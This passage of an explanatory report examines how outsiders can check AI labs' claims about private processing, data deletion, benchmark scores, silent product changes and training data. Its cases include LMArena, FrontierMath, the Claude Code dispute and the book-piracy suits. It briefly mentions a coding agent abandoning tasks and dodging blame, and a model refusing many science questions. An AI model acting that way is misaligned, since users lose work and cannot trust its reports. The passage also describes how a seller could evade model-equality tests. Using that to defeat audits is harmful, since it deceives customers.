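Meta gives other companies a larger role. The WhatsApp app checks that AMD, which makes the processors, has vouched for the server, and that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has logged the server's software. In May 2026 Meta extended the system to Incognito Chat, a feature for private conversations with its AI assistant (Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026)). A legal analysis, *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, calls the protection "architectural rather than contractual", meaning that it comes from how Meta built the system, not from a promise about Meta's behavior.

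OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention through contracts. OpenAI, for example, describes the arrangement without giving customers any technical way to check it. A contract is still worth having because a customer can sue over a breach, but she has to discover the breach first.

### Where the evidence can fail

The attested systems are hard to build correctly. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity (Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025)). Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several in detail. In one, the server loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have used the file to load code that copied every message, and users' phones would still have received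 a valid attestation.

Another flaw was that the attestation contained nothing to show that the server had produced it for the current connection. Someone who broke into one server and stole its attestation and keys could have set up a fake server anywhere and kept presenting the old attestation to new users. Meta's servers now include a random number from the user's phone in each attestation, so old attestations no longer work.

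Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four more. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and gave its reasons. Trail of Bits thinks other companies' systems probably contain similar mistakes. It also found that outsiders could not yet fully reproduce Meta's server software, so they could not fully verify that the running program matched the source code.

Physical access is a harder problem. The lab, or a company it has hired, owns the building where the servers are, and someone who can open a server may be able to attack the processor or its memory in ways that a remote hacker can't. In April 2026 Trail of Bits pointed to recently published physical attacks on the protected environments of AMD and Intel, and noted that AMD's design does not fully defend against advanced attacks of this kind. An attacker who extracted a processor's signing key could use it to vouch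 for any program.

Meta has responded by publishing a list of the processors it authorises. This should stop a stranger from buying an AMD processor, extracting its key and posing as Meta. It protects users much less from Meta itself, which chooses the processors on the list.

Even without a physical attack, users have to trust whoever designed the chips. Anderson and colleagues explain that cryptographers can compute on data without decrypting it, but that a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle. For the foreseeable future the chips must work on readable data, so their designer could add a hidden way to extract it. Google designs the chips in its own system, while Meta buys its chips from AMD and Nvidia and would need their help to extract data this way. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025,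 last updated October 2026) treats collusion with the company's hardware suppliers as out of scope.

A dishonest developer could also obey all the rules and exploit whatever outsiders are not allowed to inspect. When the model in Meta's system needs to search the web, it writes a query based on the user's message and the surrounding conversation, and the server sends the query in readable form to Meta's ordinary computers. Meta allows up to five queries per message, each up to 100 characters long. It logs the hashes of the model and its standing instructions but keeps their contents private. If Meta instructed the model to slip names or medical details into its queries, every attestation would still be valid, and outsiders couldn't detect the instruction from the published programs.

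There is no evidence that Meta does this. Users can read each query and switch web search off, and Meta says it doesn't link queries to a user's identity. But the example shows why outsiders learn less from a hash when they can't read what it identifies.

The public log is useful only if the company keeps it up to date. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of Meta's log in May. Ten had not been set up, and the other 30 were still at their starting number. According to Meta's white paper, this number goes up with every new signature, and Meta publishes one of the lists in the log every three hours, so an active section should soon move past its starting number. Secorizon may have looked at sections that Meta wasn't using. As TechRepublic notes, the finding raises doubts about the outside check but doesn't show that Meta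 could read anyone's chats.

Most users will never look at such a log, though its existence may reassure them. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports a study in which greater transparency made people more comfortable sharing personal data. The study also found misconceptions about what transparency meant.

### Why a lab cannot prove deletion

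Attestation shows which program one machine is running, but a claim that a lab has deleted a file covers every machine the lab has, along with its backups and its employees' laptops. The lab could let an auditor watch someone wipe a disk, but an engineer might have copied the file the day before without changing the original. xAI's promise to delete the code that Grok Build had collected has this problem because the code had already reached ordinary cloud storage, so no hardware attestation could now show that every copy was gone.

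A company can offer better evidence that it kept no copy of a customer's data if it restricts copying before the data arrives. Apple's servers encrypt their working disk with a random key, and the chip discards the key whenever the server restarts, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. This works only if the program never sent the data anywhere else, so researchers have to examine the program too. If they find no way for it to do that, and the hardware is sound, the customer has good evidence that Apple never had a lasting copy and doesn't need proof that Apple destroyed one.

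### The ChatGPT preservation order

In 2025 the court hearing the lawsuit by The New York Times and other news organisations ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it had promised to delete within 30 days. The court wanted to know whether these chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

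In January, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats of people who had requested deletion. OpenAI objected that users had chosen to delete their chats and that many privacy laws protected such requests. By May it still had not said whether it would preserve the chats without an order. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

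The order covered ChatGPT customers with Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions but not those with Enterprise or the version for universities. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI complied immediately but took more than three weeks to notify the affected users publicly. The order was in the public court record, but someone who deleted a chat about an illness on May 20 would probably have assumed it would be gone by late June.

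OpenAI and the news organisations later agreed to end the order, and Wang approved the agreement on October 9. As of September 26, OpenAI no longer had to save newly deleted chats, but it had to keep most of what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that OpenAI also had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged. OpenAI says that it stores the saved chats separately and that only a small legal and security team can open them, but outsiders have to take this on trust as well.

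On May 12, the day before the order, OpenAI could have used attestation to show that its servers were running a program that deleted chats on schedule. That evidence would have been accurate but out of date a day later. A company can't guarantee that it will delete data in a month, because a court may forbid it to.

The order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had stored none of their data. Enterprise customers were exempt only because the court left them out, and another judge might decide differently. A court could also order a company to start storing data it had never kept. A company with a system like Apple's would then have to release a new program and enter it in the public log. Outsiders could see that the software had changed and, within 90 days, examine the new version.

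## Testing whether the product is the one described

Attestation can show which program a server is running, but most customers of AI labs get no such evidence and have to judge a model by its answers. They may want to know whether the model on sale is the one that received the published score, and whether it has changed since they started paying for it.

### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena is a website that shows a visitor two answers to her question from unnamed models and asks which she prefers. It turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale from chess. A model that leads another by *D* points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of their contests. A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

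When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it cited an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, in an announcement reproduced by Willison. That rating put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the released Maverick didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that LMArena's voters had seen. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the explanation was in Meta's fine print, which described the LMArena version as "optimized for conversationality".

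LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, tightened its rules and added the released model to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the earlier entry was a customised model. The Decoder (2025) cautioned that the gaps between models were often small, so a fall of 30 places may sound worse than it was.

Meta's spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised entries and that Meta had correctly labelled this one experimental. But the label did not tell readers that the rating didn't apply to the model they could download. Meta's claim was therefore literally true but misleading, much like what philosophers call paltering, which they distinguish from lying. Yann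 LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reports.

Choosing among many versions can also inflate a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that LMArena let companies test several private versions at once without having to release them all, and that Meta had tested 27 in the month before Llama 4 came out. Suppose 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings would on average be about 20 points too high. A company that published only that rating would be reporting a real result that was partly due to luck.

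### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. Earlier models had managed about 2%, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested the released o3 the following April and measured roughly 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

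Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, and it may have given the model more computing power for each problem. The two also used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch's.

Another, simpler reason was that the two o3s were different models. OpenAI told ARC Prize, which runs another reasoning test, that the released o3 could not use as much computing power as the December preview. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also confirmed the released model was smaller and had a different architecture. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI publicly explained that it had tuned the product for speed. None of this suggests that OpenAI made up the 25%, but the score came from a model that customers could not buy or retest.

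OpenAI also had an advantage over other labs. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had paid for 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI had a verbal agreement with Epoch not to train models on the problems.

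The 50 withheld solutions let outsiders check that agreement. If a model did much better on problems whose solutions OpenAI held than on equally hard ones whose solutions OpenAI had never seen, Epoch would have reason to suspect OpenAI had trained on the answers. Epoch was still completing this set in January 2025, so it could not yet vouch for OpenAI's score.

Epoch has also changed its test since then. In November 2025 it let models use ten times as much text on each problem, because they kept reaching the limit. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems, it released a new version of the benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 both came from the old version, so neither can fairly be compared with a score from the new one.

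By 2026 it had become harder to tell which model had earned a score, because a single product could use more than one. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses a question for safety reasons, customers can have an older model, Opus 4.8, answer it instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a set of graduate-level science questions run by Vals AI, an independent tester, the combination scored 93.18%, but Fable 5 scored only 55.56% when Vals counted its refusals as failures. Across Vals's whole index the difference was tiny, 75.14% against 74.92%. A customer who works in biology would want to see both science scores.

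### The Claude Code complaints

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and its customers had a long dispute over the second question, whether a product has changed. Over several weeks in March and April, users complained that Claude Code abandoned tasks midway, ignored instructions and made more mistakes. Some called this "AI shrinkflation", meaning they were paying the same price for a weaker product. Many suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model to save computing power, perhaps for its new model Mythos.

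There were reasons to doubt users' complaints that the model had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned habituation, in which people get used to an impressive tool and start noticing its flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reported that users had also accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, which OpenAI denied. But Anthropic had confirmed in September 2025 that bugs were lowering the quality of some answers, though it denied doing this on purpose, as Willison recorded at the time.

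On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, supported the complaints with a posted analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. The files contained 234,760 tool calls, which are the model's requests to read a file, edit one or run a command. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a longer document posted by benvanik (2026), contains the same figures and credits Claude with the analysis.

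| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis also estimated that the model's reasoning before it acted had become about 67% shorter by late February. Claude Code had begun to hide this reasoning in March, so the estimate relied on the length of a signature attached to each block of reasoning. In the 7,146 blocks where both the reasoning and the signature were visible, their lengths had a correlation of 0.97.

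These detailed records of what the agent did are better evidence than anecdotes, but they come from only four software projects. The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in early March, across more projects. Some of the extra interruptions may have come from supervising so many agents at once. A script that caught the agent stopping early or dodging blame raised 173 alarms from March 8 on and none before, but this is weak evidence. The user wrote the script in response to those incidents, so it may not have existed earlier.

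Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo but disputed the main conclusion. He wrote on Hacker News, as bcherny, that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He named two other changes that might have affected the results. On February 9 the new model Opus 4.6 had begun to set the length of its own reasoning, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" setting to medium, though users could raise it again. Cherny replied "This is false" to the charge that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code. His colleague Thariq Shihipar said on April 11 that the company does not degrade its models to cope with demand, according to VentureBeat (2026).

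### What Anthropic found

On April 23 Anthropic published its own investigation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Less reasoning before each answer |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user resumed a session after an hour | March 26 | April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, so the agent became forgetful |
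| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic had struggled to reproduce the problems. Many of its staff used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most of their sessions. The company had also tested the instruction about short answers for several weeks without seeing a decline. The 3% drop, which affected both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, appeared only when engineers ran a wider set of tests. Anthropic promised to run such tests before every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and to have more of its staff use the public version.

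The users were right that the product had got worse, but on the evidence so far they were wrong to think that Anthropic had changed the model. All three faults lay in the software around it, as Willison (2026) also concluded. Anthropic's assurance that its API was unaffected still rests on the company's word, but the technical details support its account of the three faults. Each fault changed something the client sent to the server: the effort setting, an instruction about old reasoning, or a sentence limiting the length of answers. Someone who had recorded Claude Code's traffic before and after each change could in principle have found all three.

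The staff denials held up less well. "We never intentionally degrade our models," Anthropic wrote on April 23. This is true if "models" means the weights. But the company had deliberately lowered the default effort setting to medium to make waits much shorter, after its own tests showed "slightly lower intelligence" at that level. A customer whose agent now makes more mistakes has little reason to care which part of the product is responsible. Cherny was right that the change wasn't secret, since Anthropic had listed it in the changelog and shown users a dialog about it. Many people evidently missed both. One developer wrote under Cherny's post that they had lost perhaps a day of work because of the new default.

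Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that some customers felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. The investigation partly supports their complaint. Between March 26 and April 10, a bug was deleting the agent's reasoning while staff were telling users about effort settings, though the staff may not have known about the bug yet.

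Nobody outside Anthropic has settled whether a shortage of computing power lay behind the changes. The company denied this to Axios, but it also told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* pointed out that the weaker Claude Code used less computing power. Saving computing power is therefore a possible motive, but so is shortening waits, and only internal records could show which one mattered. Laurenzo's data provide little support for the shortage theory, because after March 8 the estimated length of the model's reasoning was about 18% lower in the evenings and at night than during American working hours, the reverse of what users had expected.

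The three changes do not fully explain that data either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) found that Laurenzo's symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit poorly. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first change, and the third change came after the logs ended on April 1. The February decline may have come from a change in the user's own work or from letting the model set how long it reasons, which Cherny had mentioned but the April report left out.

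### How many tasks it takes to detect a decline

The most widely shared measurement in the dispute was one of the weakest. On April 12 BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark called BridgeBench, announced that Opus 4.6 was "nerfed" because its accuracy on a test for made-up answers had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Paul Calcraft calling the claim "incredibly bad science".

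A standard formula gives the number of tasks needed in each period to detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, if the model either passes or fails each task:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (the power). For BridgeMind's figures, *p̄* is 0.758 and the top of the fraction is about 2.85. Dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives about 127 tasks in each period.

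With six tasks in one period and 30 in the other, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 17 points. The reported fall was 15 points, so it could easily have been due to chance. The gap between the two o3 scores was also about 15 points, but OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the standard error was under four points. That gap was almost certainly due to the differences in the model and the test rather than chance.

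BridgeMind had also added new tasks, which may have been harder. On the six tasks that both runs shared, Calcraft found that the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one made-up answer. Six pass-or-fail tasks can't produce a score of 87.6%, so BridgeBench probably gives partial credit. In that case, somewhat fewer than 127 tasks might be enough. Running the same tasks in both periods also helps, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

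Small declines take far more tasks to detect. Detecting a fall from 83% to 80% takes about 2,600 tasks in each period, because halving the size of the decline roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. Anthropic found a drop of about this size from its instruction to keep answers short, so an ordinary customer would have had little chance of measuring it. News reports often emphasize even smaller gaps. Nolan cites a finding by the security company Veracode that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, "up from 51%" for an older model. Confirming that one-point difference would take about 39,000 tasks for each model.

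Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A customer who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week should expect two or three a year from a model that never changes. If hundreds of people do the same and only those who get an alarm post their results, readers will see frequent reports of declines that never happened.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Tests for a swapped model are most useful for models with published weights, such as Llama, which many companies run and sell access to. A seller can save money by running a compressed version or a smaller model under the same name. These tests use the full text of each answer, so they can detect a change with fewer questions than a benchmark, which uses only a score for each answer.

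1. The tester chooses some prompts and sends each one to the service several times. The answers vary because the model picks words partly at random.
2. She sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a reference copy of the model on a computer she controls.
3. A program measures how similar the answers are, both within each group and between the two groups.
4. The program mixes up the two groups at random thousands of times and repeats the measurement. If the real groups differ more than 95% of the shuffled ones do, the tester concludes that the service and the reference copy give different distributions of answers.

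A common measure for the third step is the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is the average similarity within the first group of answers, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among the service's answers, 0.58 among the reference copy's, and 0.50 between the two groups. The squared discrepancy is then 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. For two identical models it would be close to zero.

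Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this approach in *Model Equality Testing* in 2024. Using a simple string comparison and an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, including compression and retraining. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two of these. An undisclosed setting or an honest bug could also change the answers, so the result doesn't show that 11 companies were cheating.

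A dishonest seller can make the test much less effective by swapping the model for only some requests. If it swaps one request in ten, the measured discrepancy shrinks to a tenth, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many samples. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on text struggled against such random swaps and against subtle compression. A seller that recognises the test prompts can also send those to the genuine model.

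Log probabilities, which show the probability the model gave each possible next word, allow a more sensitive test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues reported that they could reveal a change as small as one step of further training. But many services don't provide log probabilities.

Nobody outside the lab has a reference copy of Claude or GPT. A customer can save a large set of answers on the day she signs up and compare later ones with those. She could learn from this that something has changed since then, but not whether the change was for the worse, or whether the model she started with was the one that earned the published score.

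She would also have to test the product she actually uses. During the Claude Code dispute, comparing answers from Anthropic's API would probably have revealed no problem, because the faults were in the coding agent. Even a test of the agent would have missed the bug that deleted its reasoning unless the tester had left a session idle for more than an hour and then resumed it.

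## Finding out what a model was trained on

Customers can test a finished product, but its training is over before they see it. Training turns trillions of words into a set of weights, and nobody can recover a list of sources from the weights. Traffic captures and attestation don't help because they show only what the software is doing now. A novelist who wants to know whether a lab trained a model on her books can question the model, ask the lab for its records or sue.

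### Measuring how familiar a text is

Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it trained on. Membership inference uses this to guess whether a particular text was among them. The tester feeds the text to the model and notes the probability it gives each word, based on the words before. (Models really work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

The usual summary of these probabilities is the perplexity. For a text of *n* words it is

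perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, and so on. Suppose a four-word text gets the probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A low perplexity suggests that the text is familiar.

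A low perplexity may mean that the model trained on the text, but it may also mean that the text is easy to predict. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM Dataset Inference* that simple sentences often get a low perplexity even if the model never trained on them. One remedy, Min-K%, scores only the words that were hardest for the model to predict. Another compares the perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program, zlib, can shrink the text.

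Researchers usually score these tests by their AUC, which is the chance that a test rates a random text from the training data as more likely to be training data than a random text from outside it. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

### Why the tests do little better than chance

Min-K%, a test of whether a model was trained on a given text, had an AUC of about 0.7 on a set of Wikipedia articles, but it was detecting the articles' age. The "seen" articles were older than the "unseen" ones. When Maini and colleagues compared training articles with held-out articles from the same collection, the AUC fell to about 0.5. When they then replaced the "seen" articles with old ones that the model had not trained on either, the AUC was still 0.7.

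A test that used far more computation did only slightly better. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models on random halves of their data, so that they could compare models trained on a given text with models that weren't. Under realistic conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model, with a billion weights, it was 0.553.

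Repetition raised the AUC for one small model from 0.620 to 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues halved the data and went through it twice. Large training runs commonly go through the data only once, so a single page leaves little trace.

Copied text can also make it hard to tell what a model was trained on. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it. If dozens of websites quote a newspaper article, a model may predict its text well without having trained on the newspaper's own page.

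*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 18 tests of whether a text was in a model's training data, using models whose developer publishes all of that data. They matched the seen and unseen texts for wording and, where they could, for date and quality. As a check, they had a program guess from the texts alone which ones were in the training data, and its average AUC was 0.50, the level of chance. The best of the 18 tests averaged 0.68. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, some AUCs moved by as much as 0.42.

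An AUC of 0.68 is too low to support an accusation. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a test that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts will catch only about 16% of the seen ones.

### Testing many texts at once

A novelist usually cares about whole books, so she can average over many passages, which makes a faint signal easier to detect. Suppose training on a passage raises its familiarity score by a tenth of a standard deviation. One passage would then provide almost no evidence of training, but with 1,000 of her passages and 1,000 comparison passages, the difference between the average scores would be more than twice its typical random error.

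Maini and colleagues built a test of this kind, called dataset inference.

1. The novelist collects passages from her published books and similar passages that the lab can't have had, such as unpublished drafts.
2. She splits both collections in half. A program runs several membership tests on the first halves and learns which of them separate published from unpublished passages.
3. The program scores the second halves with the tests that worked, and a standard statistical test compares the averages.

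Maini and colleagues tested the method on models with known training data. It distinguished training texts from held-out texts in every subset they tried, with *p*-values below 0.1, and gave no false positives when they compared two held-out sets. To use it, the novelist would need the model's word probabilities, which Maini and colleagues expect a court or another neutral party to obtain for her.

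Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even this would not convince a judge. To know how often a test accuses falsely, the novelist would have to know how the same model would have behaved if it had not trained on her books. Only the lab could retrain it without them, at enormous expense. Comparing the published chapters with drafts is a poor substitute, because publishing a book changes what other people write. Reviewers quote it and fans discuss it, so a model trained on their pages might predict the published chapters better than the drafts even if it never trained on the book.

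Two papers from November 2026 improve the tests but don't fully answer this objection. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, use only the model's answers, not its probabilities. They ask the model for the next word in a document twice, with and without related documents placed before it. Related documents usually help with unfamiliar text but can interfere with text the model has memorised. Across 11 open models, with at most 3,200 requests per collection, the test identified 89% of the collections used in training and wrongly flagged 5% of those that were not.

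The unseen collections were all newer than the models, and the Wikipedia test had the same flaw. Lau and colleagues reply that a difference in age can hardly explain why helpful documents make predictions worse. They call their results on commercial models mainly exploratory.

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a way to list documents that a model was probably trained on, while limiting the expected share listed by mistake. If a publisher set the limit at 10% and the list had 200 papers, at most about 20 would be there by mistake on average. But this guarantee requires comparison papers of the same kind that the lab definitely didn't use, and a publisher may need the lab's help to find them.

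### Planting a marker

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting something random in a text before publishing it. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, a tester would measure how likely the model finds that number compared with the alternatives. If the real number is among the *k* likeliest of *N* possible numbers, the chance of a false accusation is at most

*k* / *N*

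There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a model that never trained on the real one has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking it in the top 1,000. The tester doesn't need to know anything else about the training data, since such a model is no more likely to rank the real number highly than any other. She can also compare the real number with a random sample of alternatives, which takes less computation but can't produce as small a probability.

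The marker has to be in the text before the lab collects it, so it can't help with a novel that came out in 2015. A poor rank also doesn't prove that the lab didn't train on the text, because the lab could have stripped out such numbers, or the model might have trained on one without memorizing it.

For older texts, Zhang and colleagues accept one other kind of proof, which is getting the model to reproduce a long passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance. Again, a failed attempt shows little, because a model can learn from a book without being able to recite it.

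### Replaying parts of the training

A lab could prove much more if it kept a record of the data, the settings and copies of the weights from different stages of training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls this record a training transcript. A checker could repeat the entire run, but that would take as much computing as the original.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a less compute-intensive procedure called a proof of training data.

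1. Before training starts, the lab computes a hash from the whole dataset and uses it to generate the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character would change both, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same model.
2. The lab saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals.
3. The checker samples the data and measures how well each saved copy predicts it. Models predict a text especially well just after training on it, so a fake copy tends to stand out.
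4. If the weights jump suspiciously between two copies, the checker repeats that stretch of training and compares the results.

With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests cost about 1.3% as much as the training, or about $1.3 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. Choi and colleagues divided their main experiment into 18 stretches of training, and repeating one would add 5% to 6% of the training cost. The checker would also need similar hardware and access to the lab's confidential data and weights.

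The method caught several simulated frauds on a small model, including one in which the developer secretly added computer code to the data for one stretch of training. It would probably not catch a lab that secretly added a single novel. Choi and colleagues say it can't yet detect copyright violations, because small additions change the weights too little. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and the data doesn't exist in advance.

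Cryptography could in principle let a lab prove how it trained a model without showing anyone the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a month of training would take more than 80 years on the same hardware.

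In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid this work by proving how the finished model performs on texts an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts they tested took 131 seconds. Such a proof doesn't reveal whether the lab trained the model on a particular book.

### What lawsuits revealed about pirated books

The clearest evidence about training data has come from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Authors who sued Meta and Anthropic learned that both companies had downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a large pirate library.

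Meta was fairly open at first. In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, it named Books3, a collection that turned out to contain pirated books, as a source of training data. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, it said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Court filings made public in early 2025 showed that Meta staff had downloaded LibGen, and that the company approved its use for Llama 3 after someone raised the question with "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. The precautions listed in an internal email included not disclosing that Meta had used LibGen.

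Few readers would have taken Meta's phrase to include a pirate library, even though LibGen is publicly available in the sense that anyone can download from it. The email shows that Meta left out the name deliberately, which is stronger evidence of an intention to mislead than outsiders usually get. OpenAI's similar phrase, "publicly available knowledge on the Internet", neither shows that OpenAI did the same thing nor rules it out.

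Meta nevertheless won the main part of the case. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training was fair use, an exception to copyright, because the authors had not produced enough evidence that it harmed the market for their books. He stressed that the ruling did not make such training lawful in general. He also left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them.

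Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup had ruled in a case that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers brought against Anthropic. Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and also bought and scanned printed ones. He held that the training was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarises the ruling less precisely, saying that AI companies could train on books they had legally purchased but not on illegal copies.

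Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each. Rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of them by April 2026. The list of works is much shorter than seven million partly because it leaves out books without a timely US copyright registration. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) says this requirement excluded large numbers of authors, and reports several appeals. According to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*, the deal sets no precedent for other companies.

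The settlement reveals less about Claude's training than some headlines suggested. The court's list contains books that Anthropic downloaded, but Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) refers to pirated books "used to train Claude". Alsup found that the company had used books from its library to train models under development, but The New York Times reported in September 2025 that Anthropic denied using pirated works in any AI it had released. That denial was never tested at trial. A novelist who finds her book on the list therefore knows that Anthropic had a pirated copy, but not whether the Claude she can use today was trained on it.

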